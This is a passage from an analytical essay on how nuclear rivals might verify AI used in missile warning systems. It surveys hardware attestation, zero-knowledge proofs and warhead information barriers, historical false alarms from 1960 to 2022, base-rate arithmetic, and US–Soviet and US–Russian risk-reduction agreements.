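The difficulty is trusting the hardware. Intel and NVIDIA, which make much of it, are American companies, and Allen and colleagues warn that nothing in the design would stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly issuing false attestations. Russia and China would surely consider this risk. The hardware is also protected mainly against software attacks, but a host state has physical control of the machine and can take it apart. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges such checks "probably not secure against sophisticated actors" who have unrestricted physical access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that they need more research before governments could rely on them to check AI work. An attestation, even a perfect one, would also cover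 only the machine that issued it.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that hashes all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. They try to avoid any processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors could later choose hashes at random and have a separate facility check the corresponding data. Optical splitters would let the host confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors.

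If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. But if a state swaps its model for one night and falsifies only one record in a million, the same number of checks has about a 0.3% chance of finding a false record. The proposal also requires someone to watch the building for hidden connections, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear-armed state allowing a rival's device on the cables of its warning centre.

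A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To use one for an AI model, the state first makes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. It then runs the model on an input and supplies a proof that the answer came from those weights. The rival can check the proof without seeing the weights. The proof relies on hard mathematical problems, so the rival does not have to trust a chip maker.

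Such proofs take a lot of computing. *zkComposer* (2026), from the chip company AMD, measured an existing system that needed 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens (pieces of text), about 1,560 times as long as the 0.095 seconds the language model took to generate them. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered these proofs and rated the method as still requiring research and development.

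Progress has been quick, though. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that can support a model with 671 billion parameters. *FlashProve-Next* (November 2026) describes a design for commercial language models in which a published commitment fixes the weights before any proof begins.

A launch detector would probably be much smaller than these language models, so computing time may not be the main obstacle. Allen and colleagues cite proving times of around a minute for simple networks with about 18 million parameters. At that speed, a thousand machines could prove the results of three million tests in about two days. The state could also produce proofs after an event, when nobody is waiting for a decision.

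Choosing the test inputs is a harder problem. The state that owns the model could choose easy ones, while realistic inputs chosen by the rival may reveal what the rival knows about missile signatures, including those of its own missiles. A related method, secure multi-party computation, would let the rival keep its inputs secret and the owner keep its weights secret during the test. It is also slow, taking roughly five minutes per token for a language model with seven billion parameters in work cited by Allen and colleagues. Even a pass or fail result gives the rival some information. A rival allowed to submit many small tests could gradually work out where the model is weak, so the two sides would have to limit the number of tests and report only a total score.

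None of these methods can show whether the sensor data were true. If a model had received the 1979 training tape as input, it could have produced a valid proof that it had done its calculations correctly, even though the resulting warning was false.

### Information barriers for warheads

Nuclear weapons experts have worked on a similar problem for decades. Inspectors who watch a state dismantle a warhead must confirm that it is real without learning its design. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) describes the risk that a state could dismantle a fake and hide the real weapon.

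An information barrier lets a detector measure the warhead in detail but shows the inspectors only a limited result. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore et al., 2026) explains that both sides then have to verify the barrier itself. The host has to be certain that it leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be certain that nobody has rigged it. Modern electronics make both very difficult, because a chip may contain millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to resolve.

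They solved this by building the barrier from about 500 ordinary electronic parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough for inspectors to X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of these parts handle the raw detector signal. The device counts neutrons in agreed time windows and shows the total on a row of lights. A sheet of uranium of undisclosed thickness in the beam stops inspectors from working out the design from the counts. In the experiment, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium, standing in for a real warhead part, from depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. The researchers have not yet worked out how to certify the parts or authenticate the rest of the equipment, including the detector.

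Inspectors would compare each warhead with a "golden copy" that they already trusted, perhaps because it came from a deployed missile they had picked at random. Similarly, they could copy an AI model from a randomly chosen warning computer. But a state can hand over a copy of its software and run something else an hour later, whereas a warhead being inspected cannot also be on a missile.

| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
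|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The file is the one the state declared earlier | Whether the file is in use, and whether it works well |
| Hardware attestation | A particular machine loaded the declared software | Whether the hardware is honest, and what other machines run |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An answer came from the declared weights | Whether the input was true, and whether the state acts on another model |
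| Warhead information barrier | An object matches a trusted example | Whether the barrier and the example are genuine |

Someone inspecting an AI model also has less to measure. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, observe that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. The missile sensor devised for the INF Treaty, for instance, measured neutrons. No comparable measurement can show whether a model will raise a false alarm. Even with physical measurements available, US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties concentrated on missiles and bombers, partly because warheads were so hard to inspect without exposing their designs.

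An AI system that both states trusted could in principle act as an information barrier, examining a secret model and reporting only whether it met the agreed requirements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as potentially very useful but dependent on favourable developments in AI technology. The two states would also have to agree that the examining system was honest. Kowitt and colleagues describe the same difficulty, but an AI system would have far more than 500 parts to check.

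### Test standards and failure categories

A state can reveal how it tests a warning model without revealing the results. It could say that it tests each sensor stream separately, tests crisis conditions as a separate group, and repeats the tests after every update. The arithmetic above supports all three practices. The state could also publish the number of clean trials it requires in each group. A rival would still have to take its word that the model had passed, but would know what the tests required.

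An inspection could also look for broad categories of failure. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that the United States assess AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) for three main problems. These are confabulation, in which a generative model presents false content with confidence; over-reliance by the people who use the system; and weak information security, including tampering with the training data. The memo suggests testing for over-reliance when operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. It also warns that realistic tests may need highly sensitive military data.

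The memo was written for the US government, but states could share a list like this with each other. If Washington told Beijing that it tested for over-reliance by tired operators, Beijing would not learn which inputs confuse an American sensor, but it might realise that it had never run such a test itself. Lin suggests criteria that could serve the same purpose. AI is less risky, for example, where people have time to review its output, where they can compare the output with a known truth, and where the rest of the system still works if the AI fails. Launch detection under launch on warning leaves people little time for review.

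Categories can be too vague to be useful. Every machine-learning system has "data problems", so a state discloses nothing by admitting to them. A more informative statement would name the category, the type of test and what happens after a failure, such as taking the model out of service until engineers have retested it. Hruby and Miller recommended in 2021 that the United States publish its research on fail-safe protocols for AI wherever this would not endanger national security. Publication would make it easier for states to agree on common terms, and other states could use the methods without an agreement.

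### Fail-safe reviews with secret findings

A nuclear fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. A state's own cleared experts carry it out, so they can look at the deployed software, the update records and the operators, none of which a foreign inspector is likely to see.

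Isabelle Williams argues in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2026) that every nuclear-armed state urgently needs a new generation of these reviews that accounts for AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that human judgment was central to decisions, and that engineers could test new technology adequately. Williams thinks AI may undermine all three assumptions. The calculations above support the concern about testing, at least for rare events that nobody can reproduce realistically.

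Williams also wants the reviews to cover more than command and control. AI used in intelligence analysis, cyber operations or targeting can influence how leaders interpret a warning, even if the warning system contains no AI. A human may formally make the decision but depend on AI-generated assessments or have too little time to question them. A useful review team would need expertise in both AI and nuclear operations, because the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand advanced AI.

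A government could announce that it had ordered a review, who was leading it, which broad areas it covered and when the next one was due, while keeping the findings secret. The announcement would be weak evidence for a rival, because a careless government could make the same one. But as with the coded locks on nuclear weapons, much of the benefit does not depend on whether the rival believes it, because any fault a state fixes as a result of the review makes its neighbours safer.

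Such reviews carry risks. A government might take a favourable review as permission to rely more on AI, or choose reviewers who will not embarrass it. Rivals could also read the announcement of a review as a sign that something had gone wrong, although a fixed schedule would make that less likely. If several states held regular reviews using the same broad categories, a missed review would be noticeable.

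A state could easily give its rival a cryptographic hash of the secret findings on the day the review ended. If a false warning later forced the state to explain itself, it could release the findings, or just some sections if it had hashed them separately, and show that nobody had rewritten them since.

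## Case reports: false warnings and accidental launches

As of December 2026, no false nuclear warning caused by modern machine learning is publicly known. The evidence on how warning systems fail, and how governments explain the failures to each other, therefore comes from incidents involving older computers and human mistakes. The best-documented cases are five false warnings and one accidental missile launch by India.

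### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland picked up the rising Moon, and its computer reported a threat at the highest alarm level. The site had begun initial operation only days before. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history of the radar network, the Moon crossed the lower of the radar's two beams and then, 20 minutes later, the upper one. The network was meant to give at least 15 minutes' warning before a missile landed. Officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command, treated the alarm as false because the computer never predicted where any missile would land. Engineers then changed the system to keep echoes from the Moon out of the computer.

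Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives a more dramatic version in which the radar indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty. Ray reports the alarm level but not that percentage.

The Air Force had told the designers to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray's summary of that requirement does not mention the Moon. Simulated tests would also have missed the Moon unless someone had thought to include it. Vehicles driving near the antennas later caused false alarms, as did satellites, and engineers had to find a separate remedy for each. Washington and Moscow had no hotline until 1963, and Ray records no contact between them about the Moon alarm.

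### Test data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. A test scenario had entered the live warning display. In *NORAD False Alarm*, White House military aide Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report on the cause to the national security adviser.

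Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies in less than a minute, because they also received data directly from the sensors. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles shown on NORAD's display. Senior officers conferred and concluded in under six minutes that the warning was false. Ten fighters and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off, but the president was not on board.

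Press reports said someone had loaded the wrong tape, and many later accounts repeat this. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion and says that test software for NORAD's computers somehow sent its data to the live display, a failure engineers could not reproduce. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but there was no money for it. After the alarm, it got a separate $16 million test facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

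President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at 3 a.m. reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles and was a minute from waking the president when he learned it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive placed the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, because the alarm that day began before 2:30 a.m. in Washington and one display showed 2,020 missiles.

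### How the superpowers discussed the 1979 alarm

Four days after the alarm, the Soviet ambassador delivered an oral message from Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, which Secretary of State Vance (1979) passed to Carter. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow such incidents. He was also alarmed by reports that nobody had told Carter or other senior officials at the time.

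Brezhnev was in effect asking for a post-incident exchange, and Washington handled the request badly. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign and recommended a sharp reply. NATO was about to decide on new missiles in Europe, and Odom feared that Moscow would use the incident to turn public opinion against them. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet policy, disagreed in a State Department (1979) memo, writing that such alerts were not rare and that Washington would surely worry about a similar one in the Soviet Union.

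The allies got an explanation before Moscow did. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), sent on 28 November, told American diplomats at NATO what had happened, how quickly officers had identified the error and which aircraft had taken off. The reply to Moscow, which followed on 4 December, called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviet government answered that this was unsatisfactory. The quarrel over European missiles explains the failure of this exchange better than secrecy about sensors does, since the basic facts were harmless and many had already appeared in newspapers.

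Brezhnev's own warning system had made the same kind of mistake twice. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a demonstration for a visiting party official at a radar site in the Soviet Far East in January 1978. The commander ran the main computer in training mode without telling anyone higher up. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. A command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 the system mistook a calibration trajectory for a real American missile.

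If Moscow had described either incident, NORAD would have had good reason to separate its test data from its live displays before November, whether or not Washington trusted the Soviet account.

### A faulty chip, 1980

On 3 and 6 June 1980 the displays again showed many incoming missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) traced the false warnings to one chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

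*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the events of 3 June from records that do not fully agree. These are its approximate times in Washington:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD gives an all-clear |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
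| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon duty officer calls a higher-level conference anyway |
| 2:51 | A command aircraft takes off in the Pacific |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts. It later installed a display of its outgoing data and changed the format of the test message.

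Hart and Goldwater, the two senators who investigated, concluded that the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war, but in 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The National Security Archive cites a New York Times report that missile crews also went on higher alert. SAC's alert continued long after the officers had stopped believing in the attack. On 6 June the error returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* reports that SAC then took another 13 minutes to stand down after the conference had ended.

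The Soviet foreign minister brought up the alerts with the American ambassador, and the Soviet ambassador did the same with Secretary of State Edmund Muskie. Muskie replied that human judgment would prevent a war. The Pentagon told the press about the chip, although Brown told Carter in July that it had not failed again in tests. Journalists also asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and go on alert themselves, which could start a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, a defence official would not assure them that this could not happen.

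### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 1983

Soviet cases are harder to judge. Podvig finds almost no documents about them, so historians rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a satellite warning centre south of Moscow. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The United States was also preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). A computer reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. A real intercontinental missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive.

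Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. But the visual picture from the satellite showed no launch, and Petrov reported a false alarm. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, especially one with so few missiles, and the satellite system was new and unproven. According to Physics Today, ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, also showed nothing unusual. A military commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Of the six cases, this is the closest to an AI warning anomaly, because the software passed its checks and still misread an unusual input.

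Petrov is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war, and some experts believe that Soviet leaders, with only minutes to decide, would have retaliated. Podvig thinks retaliation was very unlikely. The alarm had apparently gone up the chain of command automatically, so other officers could judge it too. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before retaliating. At most, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command, which made a launch order technically possible but did not order a launch. Podvig's argument is persuasive about 1983, but it is less reassuring about the present because Russian doctrine has explicitly mentioned launch on warning since 2020.

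Moscow kept the incident secret, and it became public only in the 1990s. A hotline call that night might not have settled much, since Washington would have denied an attack even if one were under way. If Moscow had explained the incident afterwards, the United States would have learned that certain lighting could confuse Soviet satellites. Even an exchange after an incident can therefore expose a weakness, unless the two sides agree to describe the cause in general terms.

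### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. A Russian radar detected it, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. The rocket was much larger than earlier ones from the same site. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), its altitude and range looked like those of a submarine-launched American Trident missile. The rocket flew away from Russia and fell into the sea after 24 minutes. A missile fired at Moscow from a submarine in those waters could have arrived in less time.

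Norway had announced the launch about a month in advance. The explanation Podvig considers most likely is that the notice never reached the radar operators and may not have reached their command centre either. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a terminal that connects Russia's leaders in an emergency. Smithsonian Magazine calls this the only known activation of such a briefcase in response to a possible attack. A history page from US European Command (EUCOM) says that Russia almost launched its missiles, and Russia Matters records a claim that senior officers advised Yeltsin to do so. Podvig reports that no disinterested source has confirmed the activation, and that some evidence suggests Yeltsin saw a demonstration of the terminal the day after the launch. Even if the terminal was active,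 Podvig knows of no account in which Yeltsin issued the preliminary command. On this evidence, the false warning did occur, but the claim that Russia nearly fired its missiles is doubtful.

### India's accidental launch, 2022

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, killing nobody. Pakistan's air force tracked it for about seven minutes. The missile carried no warhead, but a radar operator could not have known that. The best signs of an accident were that it flew alone and nothing followed it.

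The two armies have a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not promptly told it about the launch. Pakistan's military announced the incident the day after the launch, and India admitted a day later that it had fired the missile, blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India held its own and in August dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. The official cause changed from a technical fault to human error within six months, so a government that explains an incident quickly may have to correct itself later.

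### Why most alarms are false

The American warning system produced far more suspicious detections than the famous cases suggest. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences held in 1979 to assess possible threats to North America, in addition to 1,544 routine ones. None of them involved an attack on the continent.

Bayes' rule, which shows how new evidence should change a probability, explains why such a record is normal. The chance that an alarm is real is

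P(attack | alarm) = (d × a) / [d × a + f × (1 − a)]

Here a is the chance of an attack on a given day, d is the chance that the system detects an attack, and f is the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. If a is one in a million, d is 99% and f is one in 1,000, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Raising d to 100% would hardly change this, because nearly all the alarms would occur on days without an attack.

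In a crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to one in 1,000 per day. The same alarm would then have about a 50% chance of being real. Petrov reasoned similarly when he considered how unlikely a surprise attack was. But an officer who thinks war is close has reason to take the same signal much more seriously, even if the sensor is no more reliable.

### When one model can mislead both sensors

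Requiring two sensors to agree makes false warnings much rarer, as long as the sensors' errors are independent. If each sensor gives one false alarm every 1,000 days, as in the earlier example, infrared satellites and radar are both wrong on the same day once in a million days, or about once every 2,700 years.

Now suppose that the data from both pass through one AI fusion model, and that this model causes a tenth of each sensor's false alarms. When it fails, it produces both at once. The shared failure has a daily chance of 1/10,000. The other nine-tenths of the errors remain independent, so each sensor still has its own false alarm on 0.0009 of days. The chance of a double false alarm is then approximately

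0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.000101

That is about once in 9,900 days, or every 27 years. The small shared fault has made double false alarms about 100 times more common. If each sensor detects 99% of attacks independently, the chance that a double alarm is real also falls:

| | Independent errors | Shared fusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Double false alarm | Once in 2,700 years | Once in 27 years |
| Chance that a double alarm is real, in peacetime | 50% | 1% |
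| Chance that a double alarm is real, in a crisis | 99.9% | 91% |

In a crisis, an officer who wrongly believed that the errors were independent would put the chance of a false alarm at 0.1%, when it was really about 9%. These numbers are invented. A good fusion model might remove many of the sensors' own errors, but to make up for the shared fault, it would have to make double false alarms about 100 times rarer.

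In the 1980 incident, the chip corrupted messages from NORAD, but officers elsewhere had separate displays that let them compare those messages with data directly from the sensors. They would lose that check if one AI-generated picture replaced those feeds. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* adds that calling a higher command centre may not help if nobody there understands how the software produced the picture.

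### What each measure would have changed

Any judgment about what would have helped rests on a small and selective record. GAO found in 1985 that NORAD was still having false events, but few of the later ones have a detailed public history. Censors removed much of Brown's June 1980 memo to Carter. All six incidents ended without nuclear use, so they cannot show how often people would fail to catch a mistake.

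| Case | Model disclosure | No autonomous launch authority | Hotline or incident channel | Post-incident exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | Perhaps, if a reviewer had thought of the Moon | No change | Little, as NORAD dismissed the alarm itself | Useful advice for Soviet radar designers |
| Test data, 1979 | Unlikely, as the problem was the link between test and live systems | No change | Could have explained why aircraft took off | Yes, as both sides had made this mistake |
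| Faulty chip, 1980 | Perhaps, as the risky message format was part of the design | No change | Could have explained why bombers started their engines | Yes, as Moscow asked twice |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Perhaps, if tests had covered that lighting | No change | Doubtful, as an attacker would also deny attacking | Yes, but at the risk of exposing a sensor weakness |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | No | No change | Yes, if it had reached the radar crew | Yes, and Norway did change its procedures |
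| Indian missile, 2022 | No | No change, as the launch was an accident | Yes, if India had called at once | Partly, as India explained the launch but refused a joint inquiry |

Disclosure might have prevented three of the false warnings, but only if a foreign reviewer had spotted a flaw the designers had missed. A state's own independent reviewers could have found the same flaws without showing them to a rival.

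An incident channel would have helped most where one government had information the other needed. India knew that its launch was an accident, and Norway knew what its rocket was. The channel helps less when the government that receives a false warning has to ask its rival whether an attack is under way. The state that causes an incident should therefore call first, even if it doesn't yet know exactly what went wrong.

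The launch rule would not have changed any of these outcomes, because no machine had the authority to launch. Its value is in preventing machines from being given that authority. People are not a perfect safeguard, as SAC showed when it repeated its alert on 6 June 1980, but they can notice when an instruction makes no sense. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent the command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one of about thirty centres obeyed.

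## The treaty record: hotlines, notifications and shared warning data

A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other if their missile warning systems detected something they could not identify and the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement was in force when test data reached NORAD's live screens in November 1979 and caused a false warning, but public accounts of that incident, and of the false warnings in 1980 and 1983, mention no such notification. Nuclear rivals have signed many agreements of this kind since the Cuban missile crisis, and the texts show fairly precisely what they were willing to tell each other.

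### The hotline, 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 their governments signed a memorandum on a direct link for emergencies. Each government had to keep its end of the line working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The memorandum did not define an emergency or require either leader to send or answer a message.

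The hotline was a teleprinter circuit, not the red telephone shown in films. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and President Johnson sent carrier aircraft to investigate. He used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying before the Soviet Union could misread the movement. The message explained activity the Soviets could see for themselves and revealed nothing about American sensors.

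### The 1971 agreement, article by article

The Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, signed on 30 September 1971, is barely two pages long.

| Article | What each government undertook | How much it left to their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons | Each decides what is necessary |
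| 2 | To report at once any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation, and to try to disarm or destroy the weapon | The duty to report applies only if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war |
| 3 | To report at once if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications | The duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war |
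| 4 | To announce planned missile launches that will leave its territory in the other's direction | Very little |
| 5 | To act, in other unexplained nuclear incidents, so that the other is less likely to misinterpret it | Each may send or request information, but need not |
| 6 | To use mainly the hotline for urgent messages | Each chooses the channel for the rest |
| 7 | To consult about how the agreement is working and about amendments | Both have to agree to meet |
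| 8 and 9 | To apply the agreement from signature, with no end date | None |

Article 3 comes closest to covering an AI warning anomaly, but it fits some anomalies better than others. Signs of tampering with a warning model would count as interference. But if the model labels a sunlit cloud as a missile, it has identified an object, though wrongly, and lawyers could argue about whether the duty to notify applies. The missiles that appeared on American screens in 1979 and 1980 did not correspond to any object.

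The government that experiences the anomaly also decides whether it could lead to war. In 1979, aircraft had already taken off, but Washington could still have argued that the risk had passed before anyone could draft a message.

Article 3 also does not require an explanation afterwards. The United States had not promised to answer questions like Brezhnev's about the cause of the 1979 alarm. It could have replied under Article 5 or proposed consultations under Article 7, but both were optional.

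The two governments could easily close these gaps in the text by adding unexplained outputs of warning software to Article 3 and setting a deadline for a follow-up message. Neither change would require access to a model. It is harder to predict whether the governments would then send the messages, because there is no known example of an Article 3 notice. Hotline traffic is mostly secret, so one may have been sent without becoming public.

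### Incidents at sea, 1972

American and Soviet warships harassed each other for much of the 1960s. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The incidents-at-sea agreement of 25 May 1972 requires ships to keep clear of each other's formations and forbids simulated attacks, such as pointing guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. Each navy must give three to five days' warning of exercises that endanger shipping and pass information about collisions to the other side's naval attaché. The two sides also agreed to meet every year to review how the rules were working.

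Those reviews come closest in the treaty record to a regular post-incident exchange. Horowitz proposes a forum on the same model, an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning. It could build on existing US–China talks about maritime incidents.

The comparison is imperfect because both crews witness an incident at sea and can argue about what happened, while usually only the owner of warning software knows when it goes wrong. An agreement on AI would therefore depend far more on governments voluntarily reporting these failures.

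### Risk reduction centres and launch notices, 1987 and 1988

In 1983 a working group started by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed US and Soviet centres that would watch around the clock for events that might lead to nuclear incidents. Their staff would also stay in contact during incidents of nuclear terrorism and discuss doctrine and forces. The centres the two governments agreed on in September 1987 do much less. They use a secure line between the US State Department and what is now the Russian defence ministry to pass on messages required by other agreements.

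*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) traces how the plan for the centres shrank. According to CIA reports from the talks, the US delegation proposed several roles for the centres, but the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping them strictly nuclear. Some American commentators nevertheless blamed the Reagan administration for the narrower plan.

The protocol to the 1987 agreement (copy held by the United Nations) has the centres send the launch notices required by Article 4 of the 1971 agreement. Urgent reports under Article 3 continued to go over the hotline. In May 1988 the superpowers extended the launch notices to every intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction. The sender must give the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours in advance. The preamble to the 1988 agreement, reproduced in Russian Life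 (2009), reaffirms the agreements of 1971, 1972 and 1987, so negotiators were adding to an existing structure.

These messages became routine, and the American centre exchanged 1,800 of them with the Soviet one in its first year. Technical staff test the line with human contact every two hours, or about 4,400 times a year. The American centre now also serves more than 50 other countries. Apart from these tests, almost all of its traffic is treaty business. In 2022 it handled about 5,000 notifications, only 12 of them classed as "service and miscellaneous".

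The line can carry unscheduled messages in a crisis, as it did on 11 September 2001. The attack had cut the Pentagon's link to the Russian military, and Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Russia that American forces had gone on higher alert and that this was "not directed at Russia". An AI warning anomaly that put forces on alert would call for much the same message.

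Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations on New START, has a professional stake in such arrangements. But the paper concedes there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented escalation. It also argues that Norway could have prevented the 1995 rocket alarm by sending its notice through the Russian centre instead of the foreign ministry. That is plausible, though someone at the defence ministry would still have had to tell the radar crew.

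### Detargeting, 1994

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that by the end of May they would no longer keep their strategic missiles targeted, so that a missile launched by accident would not hit a city. One launched from an American silo would fall into the ocean.

Neither side can check whether the other has kept the promise, because the targets are data in a missile's computer and crews can restore them within minutes. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a critic of high alert levels, argued that a Russian missile launched by accident would revert to its wartime target. The promise therefore added no time for decisions in a crisis and may have done little to reduce the danger of an accidental launch.

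Like detargeting, the rule of no autonomous launch authority concerns software and procedures that a satellite cannot see. But a government can undo detargeting with a few commands, while it would probably need months or years to build and test a machine that could order a launch. More people would therefore know about a broken promise on launch authority, and a spy or defector would have more time to reveal it. Detargeting shows that nuclear rivals will make a promise nobody can verify, but they may have done so because they gave up almost nothing by making it.

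### A shared warning room in Colorado, 1999–2000

The agreements so far cover what governments do and what they tell each other about their own actions. In September 1998 Clinton and Yeltsin went further and agreed to share information from their early-warning systems. Russia's network had decayed since the Soviet collapse. Steinbruner explains in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* that it could not continuously watch every route of attack with even one kind of sensor, while the United States could do so with two. These gaps endangered the United States as well, since Russia might act on a false alarm.

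Talks stopped in the spring of 1999, when Russia objected to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo. They resumed because of fears that the millennium bug would make computers fail when the year changed to 2000. On 13 September 1999 the US and Russian defence ministers agreed to set up a temporary centre at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado. *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data* (Kozaryn, 1999) reports that the Americans agreed to give Russian observers missile warning information and news of other potentially destabilising events, such as airspace violations.

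The joint centre opened 99 days after the signing. Eighteen Russian officers worked there with Americans from 21 December to 16 January, and both sides reportedly enjoyed the experience. The risk to American secrets was small because the base was separate from the main warning centre in nearby Cheyenne Mountain, and the Americans chose what to show.

### The joint centre that never opened

In June 2000 Clinton and Russia's new president, Vladimir Putin, agreed on a permanent version in Moscow, the Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC). Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) gave a cost of $7 million and a planned completion date of June 2001. The White House's *The President's Trip to Europe* (2000) contains the full agreement, including what each side would have revealed.

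Officers from both countries would have worked side by side and exchanged reports on launches their systems detected. Each report would give the launch time to the minute, the location, the general type of missile, its direction to the nearest degree, where and when it was likely to land, and whether there was one missile or several. The reports would arrive in close to real time "if possible". Article 4 excluded any mention of which sensor had produced the data.

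The format protected the sensors but made the reports less useful. Rounding the direction to the nearest degree could throw the predicted path off by about 56 km after 10,000 km of flight. The word "multiple" would cover both two missiles and two hundred, a difference a commander would most want to know. Because Russian officers could not tell whether a report came from infrared satellites or radar, they could not have used it properly as an independent second source. Steinbruner observes that Russia would have received roughly what the United States already gave its allies.

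Even this exchange would have revealed something about each side's coverage, because both would report launches by either country. If Russia failed to report an American test, the Americans would learn of a gap in Russian coverage. Russia had less to lose from this because the Americans already knew about its gaps.

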